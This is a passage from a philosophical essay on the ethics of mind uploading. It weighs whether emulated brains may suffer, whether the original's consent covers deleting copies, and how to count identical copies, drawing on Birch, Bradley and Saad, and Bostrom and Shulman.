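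Crude models are another difficulty. Bradley and Saad observe that scientists already use large brain simulations to study disease, often without any apparent ethical reflection. Their example is *Simulated brain networks reflecting progression of Parkinson's disease* by Jung, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), who built models from brain scans of 51 healthy people and 60 patients. The researchers explain that doctors may operate on a living brain only for a good therapeutic reason, whereas simulated brains have "no such limitations regarding virtual interventions", such as cutting the connection between the two hemispheres.

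A general rule of assuming without evidence that uploads have no subjective experience would let researchers do anything to them. The assumption is harmless in the study by Jung and colleagues, which divides the brain into 82 or 114 regions and simulates only the combined activity of the cells in each. The result is more like a weather map of a brain than an emulation, and nobody has a good reason to think that it feels anything. The danger is that researchers will keep making the assumption as models become more detailed. If modellers add a little detail every year, no single year's model will stand out as the one that needs an ethics committee.

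In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough for people to identify what might harm the being and design precautions. He argues that people owe such a being precautions in proportion to the risk. To be proportionate, a precaution must be permissible in principle, reduce the risk enough, go no further than reasonably necessary, and fit with how society handles comparable risks. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to make these judgements, which involve values as well as science.

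The Parkinson's models would fail Birch's test, but Ann's upload would probably pass. Several serious theories of consciousness imply that the upload would feel, and doctors would know where to look for signs of pain because its simulated neurons correspond to Ann's. Birch's approach is more flexible than Sandberg's. Sandberg would treat the upload the way people treat Ann, whereas a citizens' panel could require pain relief for the upload without deciding whether it may inherit Ann's house.

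### What a small chance of pain amounts to

Suppose a company studies chronic pain by running a thousand copies of an upload for a thousand hours each. After six weeks, the copies have shown every sign of severe pain for a combined million hours. If there is a 5% chance that they feel it, the expected amount of severe pain is 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 hours, or nearly six years.

An ethics committee can ask whether it would approve the study if it were certain to cause 50,000 hours of severe pain. If not, a 95% chance that nobody is hurt is a weak excuse for going ahead. Yet the copies would be owed no consideration by the median standard in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, because 5% is far below 65%. Further studies would not average out the risk either. If one upload of this kind feels pain, the others probably do too, so the company is harming either all of them or none.

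Bradley and Saad tell a longer story about an emulation called Emma. In 2080 a company builds her by combining the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her first states are so disordered that it is unclear whether she is conscious. She needs the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity before she can think coherently, during which the engineers delete many versions of her. Later they induce fear and anxiety whenever she has thoughts they don't want, and test her loyalty by making her live through betrayal and bereavement. Employees with ethical doubts tend to leave quietly.

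The story is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why people inside such a company would be poor judges of the evidence. Bradley and Saad point out that the company has an incentive to prevent the *appearance* of suffering rather than suffering itself. They see an advantage in discussing emulations now, since nobody yet makes money by discounting emulations' interests. They also warn that an emulation with an unusual mind might suffer in ways no human can imagine, and that engineers who checked only for familiar signs of pain would miss it.

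An upload could do little to protect itself. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's remark that an upload's mental states "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". Chomanski compares the upload to a child with an undetectable implant that lets one man change the child's moods and personality, or kill the child, by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks creating such a child would be permissible if everyone could be trusted to act justly, but clearly wrong in a world of selfish people who enjoy cruelty.

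But a person's good character protects an upload only if that person thinks it might feel something. A kind man who is certain that an upload feels nothing could wipe its memory every evening with a clear conscience, as he might reset a phone. Chomanski reports that the philosophers Thomas Metzinger, John Basl and Sander Beckers fear that researchers could create suffering on an enormous scale through engineering errors, without ever finding out. Metzinger would ban research on artificial consciousness, while Basl proposes milder safeguards.

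### Very small chances and very large numbers

If a 5% chance of a million hours of pain matters, a critic can ask whether smaller chances of larger amounts matter too. A hundred billion microchips running all year would run for nearly a quadrillion hours. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that every one of those hours involved pain, the expected total would be about 876,000 hours of pain, more than seventeen times the expected total in the pain study. But no one thinks we should switch off all microchips. As in Ann's own sum, a tiny probability can determine the conclusion if the imagined harm is large enough.

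Birch's test rules out the microchips because nothing suggests a realistic possibility that they suffer. "One in a billion" here only means that nobody can disprove that they do. The microchips might just as well be enjoying themselves, so switching them off could do as much harm as good. A threshold such as Sebo and Long's also rules them out, but it counts a chance just above one in a thousand and ignores one just below it, however many beings are involved.

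None of this is a reason to ignore the uploads in the pain study. Arguments that many philosophers accept support the view that these uploads have experiences, and an upload that screams is more likely to be in pain than in bliss. But the objection shows that multiplying probabilities by numbers of victims is a bad way to decide which things might feel.

### The case for unplugging

Unnecessary caution can also harm people. If a committee had to approve every virtual operation on a crude brain model, patients with Parkinson's disease might wait longer for better treatment. Computers used to keep an unfeeling upload comfortable would be unavailable for other work. A widower might devote his last years to a program and neglect his living children. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Birch warns that millions of people will mistakenly credit chatbots with humanlike experience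 because chatbots imitate human talk so well, though he thinks stranger forms of machine consciousness may be possible.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go much further. They imagine a machine and a premature baby that depend on the same plug, with only enough power for one of them. The machine declares that it is conscious and afraid to die, while the baby can't say anything. They would unplug the machine, and argue that doing so would harm nobody:

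1. Physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical, cannot explain why any physical process should come with experience.
2. "Biological idealism" is a better view. It treats experience as fundamental, and living bodies as what subjects of experience look like from the outside.
3. A subject has to be separate from the rest of the world, and the only physical way to stay separate is autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own parts from raw matter.
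4. Computers do not produce themselves. Their parts come from factories and their goals from designers.
5. So a computer can imitate a subject but cannot be one.

Bekkers and Ciaunica conclude that the probability of a conscious AI is close to zero. They also call mind uploading incoherent, because "one cannot upload the terrain by copying the map". They therefore think the precautionary principle supports the opposite of what Sandberg recommends. They argue that human empathy is limited, so every moment spent caring for a machine is taken from a living being, which they call "vital leakage". They also fear that people who treat machines as conscious will become detached from their own bodies and selves. They say the safe course is to police the boundary between living things and imitations.

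Almost everyone would save the baby, even people who think the machine might well be conscious, because the baby's capacity for experience is far less doubtful. So the choice doesn't show that the machine feels nothing, or that hurting it is acceptable when nobody else needs the plug. The fear of vital leakage assumes that kindness to machines uses up people's kindness, which Bekkers and Ciaunica assert but do not measure. It might instead give people practice at being kind.

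Their low probability also depends on their theory. They accept that evidence alone cannot decide between physicalism and idealism, and prefer idealism because they find it simpler and more coherent. Someone who is 90% sure the theory is right, and who thinks a good upload would have an even chance of being conscious if it is wrong, should put the chance of a conscious upload at 5%, the same figure that gave 50,000 expected hours of pain. Only someone almost certain of this disputed metaphysical theory should put the chance close to zero.

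Bekkers and Ciaunica say what would count against their view. They predict that if surgeons gradually replaced a patient's neurons with chips, she would feel more and more detached. Her thoughts would come to seem mechanical or foreign, until only "a speaking automaton" was left. They cite artificial limbs as a mild analogy. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one person described using a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an artificial leg does not send the brain the signals the old leg sent, so people would naturally notice the difference. The chips in the thought experiment would send exactly the same signals as the neurons.

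They add that if a patient behaved and described herself just as before, even after complete replacement, this would be evidence against their theory. Yet they also predict that her behaviour would not change, and describing oneself is behaviour. If their prediction came true, she would say that she felt fine, which by their own standard would count against the theory. The test could therefore not confirm their view, and it gives no reason to be less concerned about uploads.

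### Does the pattern view license ending a life?

People who hold the pattern view may accept that Ann has experiences now but deny that she needs an unbroken stream of experience to survive. No observation has settled whether she does. Competent adults may still risk their own lives on a theory, within the limits that apply to any dangerous choice, but whether someone else may risk Ann's life on it is a separate question.

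Suppose a surgeon destructively scans a healthy patient in his sleep, without asking him, and starts the upload at once. If the surgeon says he has harmed nobody, he is assuming that the pattern view is correct, that the scan captured the whole pattern, and that the upload is conscious. If he is 90% sure of the first, 90% sure of the second given the first, and 90% sure of the third given the other two, he can be only 73% sure that his patient is alive. He would deserve prison for taking a 27% risk with a healthy man's life, without consent or a medical reason, even if the patient survived.

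In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson suggests a rule that needs no theory of identity and forbids any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, "except possibly by their owner". Deleting the last copy of an emulated brain would revolt him as much as killing. Under this rule, the surgeon may not destroy his patient's brain, because any detail the scan missed would be lost for good. Ann could perhaps destroy her own. But the rule would let someone torment an upload as long as he kept a backup, so it can't replace precautions against pain.

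Defenders of the pattern view can reply that inaction may also rest on an unproven theory. Suppose an unconscious man has hours to live and left no instructions, and a scan would work only if doctors did it immediately. If they refuse and the pattern view is true, they let him die when they could have saved him. If they scan him and the continuity view is true, he loses a few hours of unconscious life. The scan looks like a desperate rescue attempt, provided that the upload would not wake to something terrible and nothing suggests that the man would have objected.

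The sleeping patient could lose decades of life, while the dying man could lose almost nothing. So the burden of proof should fall on whoever would take more from another person if they were wrong. The pattern view can justify a last attempt to save someone, but not ending a life that would otherwise continue.

### If nobody has experience

Illusionism sounds like the most dangerous denial, because if nobody feels pain as philosophers usually describe it, it is unclear what is wrong with hurting people.

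The philosopher Keith Frankish, who popularized the name "illusionism" with *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), answers that the view rejects a theory of pain, not pain itself. When Ann burns her hand, she snatches it away, can think of nothing else and desperately wants the pain to stop. Illusionists accept that all of this is real. They deny only that there is also a private quality that no description of her brain could capture. They think she believes in such a quality because introspection misrepresents what her brain is doing. On this account, torture is wrong because of what it does to its victims, which is the same whether or not illusionism is true.

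This answer gets some support from brain-damaged patients who say they still feel pain but do not mind it. Some even smile when a doctor pricks them. Their pain seems far less bad than other people's, which suggests that much of what makes pain bad is how people react to it. A critic can reply that minding pain is also something people feel, and that these patients have lost the worst part of the experience.

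Kammerer, an illusionist himself, thinks illusionists need a fuller account of value. In *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019), he points out that many things seem good or bad because of how they feel. Illusionists who accept this link between value and experience may have to give up much of ordinary morality, since they think no such experience exists. Those who reject it must explain why so many people find it obvious and what else makes pain bad.

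Kammerer's later suggestion of basing ethics on desires still explains most of what is wrong with torture, because a torture victim wants relief as urgently as anyone can want anything. It fits other cases less well. If sophisticated desires matter more, a newborn's pain should matter less than an adult's, which few people will accept. Kammerer can answer that a simple desire may still be extremely strong.

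The evidence for illusionism is indirect. If neuroscientists could explain everything people say and believe about their experience without mentioning experience itself, illusionists would have a good case that the brain produces a false belief in it. Opponents would reply that an explanation of why people say they are in pain leaves out the pain, which is the one thing they can't be mistaken about.

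If illusionism is false, the harm depends on what its supporters have concluded from it. Those who follow Frankish will give the same painkillers as everyone else, so their patients are no worse off. The danger lies in concluding from "experience is not what it seems" that "pain is nothing to worry about", which illusionism doesn't require.

Illusionism also doesn't justify ignoring an upload's pain. If pain consists in how a mind reacts, an upload that reacts as Ann did is in pain in the only sense that anyone ever is. The greater risk is to people like Ann, because clinic staff who accept illusionism could sincerely tell her that the upload will have everything she has now. If illusionism is false and the upload feels nothing, she will have given up her experience because of a philosophical mistake.

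### Before and after the scan

Whether it is dangerous to assume that an upload has no subjective experience depends on the decision being made. Before a destructive upload, the risky assumption is that the upload will have experience, because a person may give up her life on the strength of it. Once the upload is running, it is risky to assume that it has none, because its owners may then hurt it without a second thought. Similarly, a hunter should assume that his gun is loaded when he hands it to a friend, but allow for its being empty when he relies on it to stop a bear, because a different mistake would kill someone in each case, even though his evidence about the gun is the same.

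Suppose a clinic is 60% sure that its uploads are conscious. A healthy man of thirty shouldn't risk fifty good years of life on those odds, but the chance of consciousness is far too high for an engineer to test pain signals on a running upload just to see what happens. The clinic can therefore consistently warn the man that his upload may feel nothing and order the engineer to treat it as conscious.

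The reversal comes from a change in who can be hurt, and both kinds of caution can apply at once. Before Ann's scan, the clinic should warn her that the upload may not feel anything, and prepare to relieve its pain in case it does. In a non-destructive upload, nobody's life depends on whether the upload is conscious, so the clinic's main concern is to avoid making it suffer. During gradual replacement, surgeons should let the patient stop at any time, in case she is losing subjective experience, but they should never reduce her painkillers just because half her brain is artificial.

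The clinic's commercial interests discourage caution. It profits if customers believe that they will wake up in the computer, but once the upload is running, it saves money if regulators believe that nobody woke up. A law could prevent a company that had sold uploading as survival from later defending itself by saying that the upload was only software. Even a company that had promised its customers nothing would have to take precautions against pain, because the upload might still feel it.

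## Does the original's consent cover what is done to the copies?

Suppose Ann's scan succeeds, and the upload is conscious, contented and sure that she is Ann. To finish the family history, she needs to search a hundred parish archives. On Monday night she agrees to go to sleep and have a hundred copies of her wake up on Tuesday morning, each with one archive to read. At midnight the clinic will keep the copy who has found the most and delete the other ninety-nine. Ann is under no pressure and understands the plan as well as anyone could, but it will be carried out on a hundred copies who did not exist when she agreed to it.

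### A lost day or ninety-nine deaths?

Some people think Ann would lose only some memories of a day's reading, because on Wednesday she will be alive and will remember one of the hundred versions of Tuesday. Others expect that a copy who realised at supper what was coming would fight for her life, even if she remembered agreeing to the plan.

Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* presents the disagreement as a video call between a digital person and their copy. The original orders a temporary copy to help with a report, half listens to the company's explanation and goes to bed. The copy wakes up in a hotel room, sees their own face on the screen and learns that they are the copy. They object that they wanted to make a copy but "didn't want to BE the copy". The original reads out the company's reply that the copy will fall asleep tonight, and tomorrow someone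 with the same body, memories and friends will wake up, missing only one day. The original asks how this is any different from going to sleep, since nearly the same thing happens every night.

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects uploads to routinely split off copies, which he calls "spurs," for a few hours' work. Each spur then ends or retires to a slower speed. He compares the end of a spur to a guest not remembering a party the next morning.

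The comparison with a lost day fits the pattern view, on which Ann survives in whichever copy the clinic keeps. Karnofsky holds something close to that view, writing in *What counts as death* that he is constantly being replaced by "other Holdens" and wouldn't mind if someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere. On the continuity view, each of the ninety-nine has her own stream of experience that stops at midnight, and it doesn't help her that another copy wakes up on Wednesday.

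Even someone who holds the pattern view should not apply the comparison too widely. A copy who has run for ten years would lose ten years, including friendships and opinions that no other copy shares. Forgetting also doesn't make pain harmless. Some sedatives leave patients awake during a procedure but unable to remember it, and those patients still have good reason to want a painkiller.

In *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, Usul tests the pattern view with a harsher bargain. An all-powerful being hands you a gun and promises that if you shoot yourself, each of your trillion other copies will receive a dollar. Usul thinks that people who hold the pattern view should accept. They could object that they would lose whatever they had experienced since the copying, but the objection would be weak if that were only a minute. Most people would surely refuse anyway.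 Their refusal makes Ann's confidence on Monday night a poor guide to what her copies will feel on Tuesday, though it doesn't refute the pattern view.

### Can Monday's agreement bind Tuesday's copies?

The argument that Ann's consent binds the copies goes as follows:

1. Each copy remembers agreeing to the plan and has the values that led Ann to agree.
2. People cannot escape yesterday's agreements by saying that they have changed since yesterday.
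3. A copy on Tuesday has changed no more since Monday than anyone changes overnight.
4. Ann knew that every copy would remember being her, so she was not making a bargain at a stranger's expense.
5. Therefore the agreement binds each copy as it would have bound Ann.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give the argument some support. Their propositions are very tentative and meant as a basis for discussion. One is that related copies may share rights and responsibilities, because two copies can resemble each other more than a person resembles herself decades earlier. This seems right about debts. If Ann borrowed money on Monday and then made copies of herself, the copies should not be able to avoid the debt by saying that somebody else had borrowed the money.

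Being deleted is different from owing money. The opposing argument is that each copy is now a separate subject with her own experiences, and that a person's consent to what someone does to her lasts only as long as she maintains it. A volunteer in a drug trial may leave at any time. A woman who has promised her brother a kidney may change her mind on the way to the operating theatre, and no surgeon may then take it.

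It is also unclear to whom a copy would be breaking a promise. If she is Ann, she made the promise partly to herself. The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that such promises cannot bind, because whoever receives a promise can cancel it, so a person who promises herself something can release herself whenever she likes. If the copy is not Ann, she has promised nothing and only remembers someone else's promise. She may still owe something to the clinic, which has reserved a hundred machines, or to the other copies, who are doing their share. But courts don't make people die for breaking such agreements, and usually order them to pay compensation instead.

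Advance directives, in which people decide now what doctors should do to them later, look like a better precedent. In a Dutch case from 2016, a doctor ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia who had asked for this in writing while she was well. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and when she tried to get up during the procedure, her family held her down. A court acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on such a request. Many people still find the case disturbing. It depended on the judgment that the woman could no longer form a will of her own on the matter, but a copy of Ann can. When a competent patient contradicts her directive, doctors follow what she says now.

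Defenders of the agreement might prefer the example of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Perhaps terror distorts a copy's judgement at midnight as the song distorted his. But wanting to stay alive is hardly a sign of distorted judgement. Ulysses also recovered his judgement and was glad he had been tied up, while Ann's copy won't exist afterwards to approve of what was done.

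In the LessWrong discussion thread *Superintelligence 18*, one participant describes a person who, before duplicating themselves, arranges for one copy to suffer abuse and the other to benefit. If the abused copy can appeal to a law against abuse, nobody can enforce the arrangement. That seems right, for the same reason Mill gave for refusing to enforce a sale into slavery. Another participant suggests that a person who complains of oppression by their own copy practically admits that they would have done the same. Perhaps they would have, but they should still have the law's protection, just as a burglar does when someone breaks into his house.

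Ann's agreement is still evidence of what each copy wants. It is an excellent guide at nine on Tuesday morning, but it becomes less reliable during the day as the copies learn things she did not know. The clinic should ask each copy again before midnight and accept a refusal. It should also ask Ann on Monday whether she has imagined being one of the ninety-nine. In Karnofsky's sketch, the copy admits to having "pictured myself as the permanent one". If Ann does the same, ninety-nine of the hundred who remember picturing this will have been wrong.

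However, a refusal has to make a difference, and at first Karnofsky's copy can refuse only the work. A copy who does nothing all day still goes to sleep in the evening, just like one who has finished the report. The original offers an alternative only if the copy keeps refusing. The copy can then retire at a slower speed, or live at normal speed as a kind of identical twin, after which neither of them may order a temporary copy again.

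If the cost of running an upload is proportional to its speed, slow retirement for ninety-nine copies at a thousandth of normal speed would cost about a tenth as much as running Ann. But each copy would experience only about eleven days in thirty calendar years. The clinic could instead pause the copies and store them until running them became cheaper. Storage would take little space at first because the copies differ from one another by only a day. Bradley and Saad doubt that this solves the problem, since somebody would have to make sure that nobody ever destroyed the backups. Storage is still better than deletion for a copy who wants to live, and where it costs almost nothing, the clinic needs a good reason to insist on deleting the copies at midnight.

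### Consent on behalf of a mind not yet made

Ann at least existed before her copies, and they inherit her opinions. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is about minds that nobody could have asked for consent. Rothblatt calls a conscious digital copy of a person a "mindclone", made by running special software on a file of the person's memories and patterns of thought. Developers would have to test this software before they knew it worked, so the earliest mindclones would be experimental subjects who had never volunteered.

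Rothblatt argues that someone else may consent for a mind that doesn't exist yet. Parents can agree to experimental treatment for a newborn, and an ethics committee could likewise act for such a mind, provided it put the mind's interests ahead of the experiment's success. Developers would build the capacities for reasoning, feeling and memory separately, then ask permission to connect a small part of each for a brief time, much as drug companies begin with tiny doses. If the instruments showed serious distress, the developers would put the mind into a sleep mode. Rothblatt accepts that they would probably still create some tortured minds by accident.

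The plan assumes that feelings do no harm until the developers connect them to a self. Rothblatt borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that pain without a self to suffer it is not personal suffering, but grants that such pain can "hurt like hell". If it hurts that much, a committee concerned with experience should want it stopped, whether or not the mind has a concept of itself.

The comparison with parents also has a gap. Parents agree to a risky treatment because their child is already ill, but a mind that doesn't exist yet needs no treatment, so a committee can't justify the risk as benefiting that mind. Rothblatt replies that nobody can consent to being born, and that people settle for a duty not to harm the child on purpose. That is fair, but it means that the committee, by signing, certifies that others have taken precautions on the new mind's behalf, rather than giving that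 mind's consent.

Rothblatt also argues that mindclones need no committee, because a mindclone and the original are one person. She reasons that someone who may have twenty-two operations on her own face may also extend her own mind into software. But a surgery patient feels the pain of her own operations, while the original would feel nothing if the mindclone hurt. The argument would also give the original complete authority over the mindclone even if she were cruel or careless, which is when the mindclone would most need a committee.

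The donors' consent settles little about what may be done to Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's story. All of the thousands of donors consented, but she did not. Her starting state averages many of their settings, so she isn't a continuation of any of them, and the company cannot rely on Rothblatt's claim that original and copy are the same person. Her first experiences are probably fragmented, like those of someone dreaming or in a psychosis, and at that point she isn't coherent enough to be asked for consent.

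The donors are much like people who donate eggs or sperm. They can agree to the use of what they give, but nobody thinks their agreement determines how others may treat the child. The company might say that Emma's life is good on balance, or add enough pleasure to make it so. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's reply to such arguments, which is that a man who has won his colleague a large pay rise may not then punch her in the nose. They add that pleasure for a later version of Emma does not benefit the earlier versions the company has deleted.

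### Copies that do not mind

So far the difficulty has been that copies might object. A company could avoid it by using only copies who don't.

Selection can make consent a poor guide to what most people would accept. If only one person in ten thousand would cheerfully work for a day and accept deletion, an employer who interviews enough volunteers will find her and can then run a million copies of her. All the workers will sincerely consent, but we couldn't infer from their consent what most people would accept. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* thinks the selection would be easy, because some people don't identify with their copies and would agree to copying with hardly any assurances about what happened to them. Such a person is agreeing on behalf of a life she doesn't regard as her own. Her copy inherits her indifference to *other* copies, so the copy may discover at once that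 she cares a great deal about herself.

Bostrom and Shulman consider informed consent necessary but not reliably sufficient. An upload who can consent should not work without it, but because of market demand for compliance, copies of one unusually obliging person could become an enormous exploited underclass. They also oppose making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to have been made.

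The other way is to edit the copy. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers have given it a deep desire to dive into the sun and send back data. Sun Probe knows where the desire came from, joyfully endorses it and feels immense pleasure while dissolving. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends making artificial people who want above all to serve us.

Bradley and Saad answer that engineers could not give Emma such values at the start. The engineers would have to train her to have them, which would mean altering someone who was not yet willing, and her later consent can't justify the process that produced it. Anyone editing Ann's copies would face the same problem, because a copy begins with Ann's wishes and loses them only through the edit. Bradley and Saad also note that doctors check consent much more carefully before taking a kidney for a stranger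 than before a routine operation that helps the patient, so consent engineered for others' benefit deserves even more suspicion. And a being made to be content should be able to reflect on its values and change them, which its makers have a strong incentive to prevent.

Bostrom and Shulman are more permissive about design. They think it is not generally wrong to give a digital mind particular motivations, though some ways of doing so may be wrong. This seems defensible for motives that leave the mind well off and able to reconsider, such as a harmless love of archives. But if a copy is made unable to care about being deleted, it won't raise the one objection that would have protected it.

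One safeguard they list against bad edits is to let an earlier saved version of the upload observe the effects and veto them. Before changing Ann's copy, the clinic would wake an unedited version, show her the result and ask whether she approved. This is much better than asking the edited copy, who will approve of almost anything, but it creates another copy whose future somebody has to decide.

Even an unedited copy's answer is less reliable than it seems. A company that can restart the same mind repeatedly can try a thousand ways of putting the question, discard the copies who refuse, and use the most successful wording with all the others. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could expose weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in every other copy. The company can also choose the mood in which a copy wakes. Emma's makers find that she is most productive at bureaucratic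 work when she believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday. For the answers of Ann's copies to be meaningful, someone other than the clinic should ask the question, and should know how many times the clinic has already tried it on other copies.

### Uploads that cannot leave

An employee who dislikes the terms of a job can leave, but a copy may not be able to. Karnofsky's copy can walk only a few blocks before reaching the end of its virtual world. Emma's makers tell her that she is an emulation confined to their facilities. She says she would prefer to leave, but security measures stop her every time she tries. Bradley and Saad compare her to an innocent prisoner. A copy's agreement to stay means little if it would be kept there anyway, or switched off, for refusing.

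Outsiders also can't tell when copies are imprisoned, because a computer running a thousand copies that are begging for help sounds like any other. Bostrom and Shulman therefore propose something like child protection services for digital minds, with the power to inspect privately owned computers. To protect privacy, the inspector could itself be a digital mind that reports any crime it finds and then discards its memories of the visit. They also observe that pirating software can amount to kidnapping when the software is a person.

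Others would prefer to let copies govern themselves. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposes treating everyone descended from one individual as a single "citizen unit" that has one vote and a basic income and settles its own affairs. This would stop anyone from winning elections by copying themselves. But the unit could also kill members when money ran short, and another participant asks how a law could then forbid it to abuse them, since the threat of death would make anyone obey. The proposer suggests moving abused copies to foster units. Copies who had changed enough could also apply for independence, up to a yearly quota, but a copy of Ann who wanted to live past Tuesday would hardly have changed enough to qualify.

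A right to leave is useful to an upload only if she has somewhere to go. The law could require every host to transfer an upload on request to a public computer that would run her at some minimum speed. Bostrom and Shulman think that such a move can count as survival and, if she consents, need not be morally objectionable. But a transfer means starting a copy at the new host and deleting the one at the old, so the law would also have to ensure that the old host kept nothing. An upload who holds the continuity view may regard the transfer as death, so she would have to be protected where she already is, through inspections of the clinic.

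### What each ground forbids

Self-determination and concern for experience condemn many of the same practices, but for different reasons, and in some cases only one of them objects.

| What happens to a conscious copy | Self-determination | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| She asks to go on, and the clinic deletes her painlessly | Objects | Objects on the continuity view; on the pattern view, objects more the longer she has lived apart |
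| The clinic pauses her for a year against her will | Objects | Does not object, since she feels nothing meanwhile |
| She freely takes on work that makes her miserable | Does not object | Objects |
| The clinic edits her, without asking, to be happy in servitude | Objects | Does not object |
| The clinic edits her, without asking, to accept misery | Objects | Objects |

The happy servant is the hardest case for people who care only about experience. They can warn that a contented copy would be worse off if her contentment failed, or that companies that can edit minds will not stop at contentment. These are good reasons for caution, but they are predictions about other cases. Objecting to the edit itself requires believing that the copy had a claim to her own values before anyone changed them.

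A miserable copy who volunteers to keep working is the hardest case for people who care only about choice. Bostrom and Shulman's rule against creating miserable minds applies before she exists, although it seems to override her choice. If a law stops Ann from starting a copy who would spend a year in misery, it frustrates only Ann's wishes, and the misery would not have been Ann's. Once the copy is running and chooses to continue the work, the argument from self-determination is much stronger, provided she can stop whenever she likes.

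### Do identical copies count once or many times?

Anyone who cares about experience also needs a way to count it. Suppose a company runs the same upload through the same painful hour on a hundred computers, with the same inputs, so that every copy has exactly the same experience. This is either a hundred hours of pain or one hour that occurs in a hundred places.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that two independent runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. If identical experiences counted only once, strange results would follow. Suppose clinics in Oslo and Lima are running the same painful hour. Stopping the run in Oslo would make nobody better off, because the pain would still exist in Lima, and the same would be true in reverse. How much harm each clinic did would depend on a machine on another continent that its staff might not know about. And if a fly appeared on one copy's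 screen, the two experiences would differ, and the amount of pain in the world would double.

A reader in the LessWrong thread *What value extra copies* suggests avoiding the sudden jump by valuing a set of copies according to its size after compression. Storage systems save space by keeping one version of a file and a note of where the duplicates belong, so a hundred identical copies would be worth barely more than one, and their value would rise gradually as they diverged. This is an odd way to measure pain, because a hundred people with toothaches do not suffer less when their toothaches are alike, though it may be a reasonable way to measure what a library contains.

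Counting every run also has difficulties. Some computers perform each calculation twice to catch errors, and it is hard to believe that an upload on such a machine feels two headaches instead of one. Bostrom and Shulman apply their rule to independent runs and list a run's robustness as another way the quantity of experience might vary, which leaves room for several answers. The rule also implies that a million repetitions of one pleasant afternoon are as good as a million different pleasant afternoons. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* expresses a common reluctance to accept this. Its author does not want more future selves, but wants as many as possible of those that exist to be happy. That attitude makes sense for someone planning their own future, but it is a bad rule for running a clinic. If one copy in a hundred is in agony, starting nine hundred happy ones reduces the proportion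 from 1% to 0.1% without easing her pain.

*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a hundred identical simulations of the whole human world, whose operators are running out of money. They can shut down ninety-nine and keep one for certain, or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving worlds is one in both cases, yet the author would choose the certain survivor and expects most people to agree. If so, people don't value a second identical world as much as the first.

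That preference concerns survival, and pain may need separate treatment. When a duplicate is shut down, everything in it still exists elsewhere, but pain in one computer is no milder because the same pain occurs in another. Someone can choose the certain survivor and still think that hurting a hundred synchronised copies is a hundred times as bad as hurting one. A company that thinks the pain is equally likely to count as 100 hours or as one hour should expect its experiment to cause 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5 hours of pain, so its doubt reduces the expected harm only by about half.

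Ann's copies are identical only until they open their archives, after which each has experiences that no one else has had. If the clinic learns before starting any copies that it can afford only fifty machines, it should start fifty and leave the rest as data. If it started them all, by the end of the day there would be fifty more people whose consent it would need before shutting them down.
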